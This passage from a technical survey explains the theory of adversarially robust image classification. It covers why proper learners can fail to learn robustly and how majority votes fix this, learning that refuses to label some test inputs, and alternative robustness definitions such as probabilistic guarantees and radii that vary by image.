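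### When the best learner leaves its own class

Adversarial and certified training both search a class of predictors, such as all networks with a certain architecture, for the one with the lowest worst-case loss on the training images. Theorists call a learner proper if it always returns a member of the class. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that requiring a learner to be proper can make robust learning impossible, even when ordinary learning is easy.

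Their construction uses 300 natural inputs, far apart from each other, whose correct label is always "positive". Every predictor in the class labels all 300 correctly, so each has perfect clean accuracy. But each also has 100 flaws, because for each of 100 inputs it labels one slightly altered version "negative". The class contains one predictor for every choice of 100 inputs, and no two predictors share a flaw.

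Now suppose that the data come from only 200 of the inputs, and that one predictor in the class has no flaws near any of them. A learner that sees 100 examples can find a predictor without flaws near those examples, so its robust training loss is zero. That predictor still has 100 flaws among the inputs the learner hasn't seen. There are at least 200 of these inputs, at least 100 of which occur in the data, and the learner can't tell from the examples which ones do. If the 100 examples are all different, about 50 flaws on average fall on inputs that occur in the data, so the robust error averages about 25%.

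Montasser and colleagues prove that for any number of examples, there is a class of this kind for which every proper learner has, on some distribution, at least a 1/7 chance of a robust error above 1/8. They combine these classes into a single class that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples. The combined class has VC dimension 1, so ordinary learning needs very few examples.

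The remedy in the example is to take a majority vote of three predictors. No two share a flawed point, so at most one can be wrong at any input, and the majority output is always "positive". The combined predictor is perfectly robust, but it isn't in the class, because every member of the class has 100 flawed points.

The same idea works for every class with a finite VC dimension. The method trains robust predictors on many small subsets of the examples, then uses boosting to choose a list of them. Boosting concentrates on the cases that earlier predictors got wrong, and it continues until at least five ninths of the predictors in the list are right for each permitted change to each training example. Their majority vote generalises to new inputs because a small number of training examples determines it.

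This result means that a low robust training loss does not in general guarantee robustness on new images, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. Networks can show a similar gap in practice. For example, one 1-Lipschitz network certifies 93% of its training images but only 62% of its test images.

But the theorem doesn't show that real networks fail for this reason. Its predictors have unrelated flaws, while a network's behaviour near one cat affects its behaviour near similar cats. Digital images also allow only finitely many changes, so the strict impossibility doesn't apply to them. At 2/255, a CIFAR-10 image has up to $k = 5^{3072}$ permitted versions. Montasser and colleagues show that with $k$ versions, a proper learner sometimes needs a number of examples proportional to $\log k$, which is about 5,000 here. The number an improper learner needs doesn't have to depend on $k$.

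The general algorithm is impractical, and none of the certified training methods described so far uses it. With 50,000 training images and subsets of ten, it would have to solve a robust training problem perfectly on each of about $10^{40}$ subsets. The number of examples the algorithm needs can also grow exponentially with the VC dimension, a limitation that *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) restates.

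Voting is common, however. Randomized smoothing votes over the base classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an input, and the resulting classifier need not belong to the base classifier's hypothesis class. Ensembles vote over several networks. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Chen and colleagues, a smoothed ensemble certifies 52.4% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75, while the best single network listed without a pretrained classifier or extra data certifies 48.5%. This is consistent with the theorem, but ensembles also reduce random variation between networks, which could explain the gain just as well.

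For neural networks, going "outside the class" is also a smaller change than it sounds, because a vote among several networks is itself a larger network with a different architecture. If such votes close part of the gap, researchers will have changed how they search for a robust predictor, while still learning from labelled examples and worst-case losses.

### Learning after the test images arrive

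A learner can move even further outside its class by seeing the test inputs before deciding how to label them. Goldwasser and colleagues (2020) studied a learner that receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, some of which an attacker may have chosen. The learner may refuse to label some of the test inputs.

A learner can refuse to label a test input when two predictors that fit the training examples equally well disagree on it, since the training data give no basis for choosing between them. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for a class of finite VC dimension that contains the correct predictor, this approach can make few mistakes on the test inputs while rarely refusing natural ones. The guarantee doesn't depend on a norm or radius, so it covers rotations and patches as well as small pixel changes.

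It doesn't guarantee a correct answer on altered images, because the learner may refuse to classify any of them. It would then score zero on certified accuracy as defined here, even if it never made a mistake. The learner also needs a whole batch of inputs and has to search for disagreeing predictors each time, which takes a lot of computation with large networks. The approach suits a company that screens thousands of uploaded files overnight better than a device that must respond to each image immediately.

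### Changing what the guarantee covers

Probabilistic robustness, which Robey and colleagues (2022) proposed, requires the label to stay correct for most changes within the radius, for example 99.9% of them, whereas all the approaches so far consider the worst case in some form. Randomized smoothing, for example, gives a guarantee that covers every change within the radius and is uncertain only because it relies on sampled votes.

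The weaker property is easy to test on any network. If about 6,900 random changes all leave the label unchanged, then with 99.9% confidence at most 0.1% of changes would alter it. An ordinary network can therefore score well on this test without giving up clean accuracy.

In high dimensions, however, the weaker property is almost no evidence that a model resists attacks. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image lies 0.25 from a flat decision boundary. A random change of length 1 moves it towards or away from the boundary by only about 0.02, because nearly all of the change goes in other directions. The chance that such a change crosses the boundary is below one in $10^{40}$, so the image passes the probabilistic test at radius 1. Yet an attacker can get a different label with a change only a quarter as long.

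The argument for this probabilistic guarantee is that many systems face random noise, such as camera noise, rather than attackers. Brau and colleagues point out that small adversarial changes rarely occur by accident. For these systems, certified accuracy measures protection against changes they will rarely encounter, and improving it in a way that lowers clean accuracy makes them worse. But researchers developed certification because attackers deliberately search for the most damaging changes. When a system faces attackers, a high probabilistic score closes the gap only because it leaves out the rare worst-case changes that caused the gap.

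Radii that vary by image are easier to defend. Changes within a fixed radius may be harmless to a clear photograph of a horse but make a blurred one unrecognisable. Requiring the same label in both cases penalises a classifier for failing at something people can't do either, so a fairer test would limit each image's radius to changes that preserve its meaning.

The correction would probably be small at the usual radii. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people could no longer reliably label 727 of 10,000 images after attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Removing all 727 from the test could raise the best certified accuracy at that radius from 41.8% to at most 45.1%, still far below what people achieve.

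Varying radii are also easy to abuse. If the designer sets each image's radius equal to the certificate the network produces, every correct prediction counts as certified and the gap vanishes by definition. The radii must therefore come from people or the data, before anyone looks at the network's certificates. Someone also has to label each test image with a radius, which is much more work than choosing one radius for all of them.

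A more ambitious option is to replace the norm with a set of changes that people ignore, such as small rotations, shifts or differences in lighting. Li and colleagues concentrate on norms because the methods for them are well developed, although attackers aren't restricted to them. Some alternatives are easier to certify. Shifting an image by up to two whole pixels in each direction gives only 25 versions, so a program can check them all and prove whether the prediction stays the same.

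Such guarantees cover changes that occur in practice but that norm bounds miss, such as a crooked stop sign. They supplement protection against small pixel changes but don't replace it, because an attacker who can edit the pixels isn't limited to rotations. No one has a formula for all the image changes that people ignore. A trained network could estimate how different two pictures look to a person, but an attacker might fool that network too, and a certificate based on its estimates would then cover the wrong set of changes.
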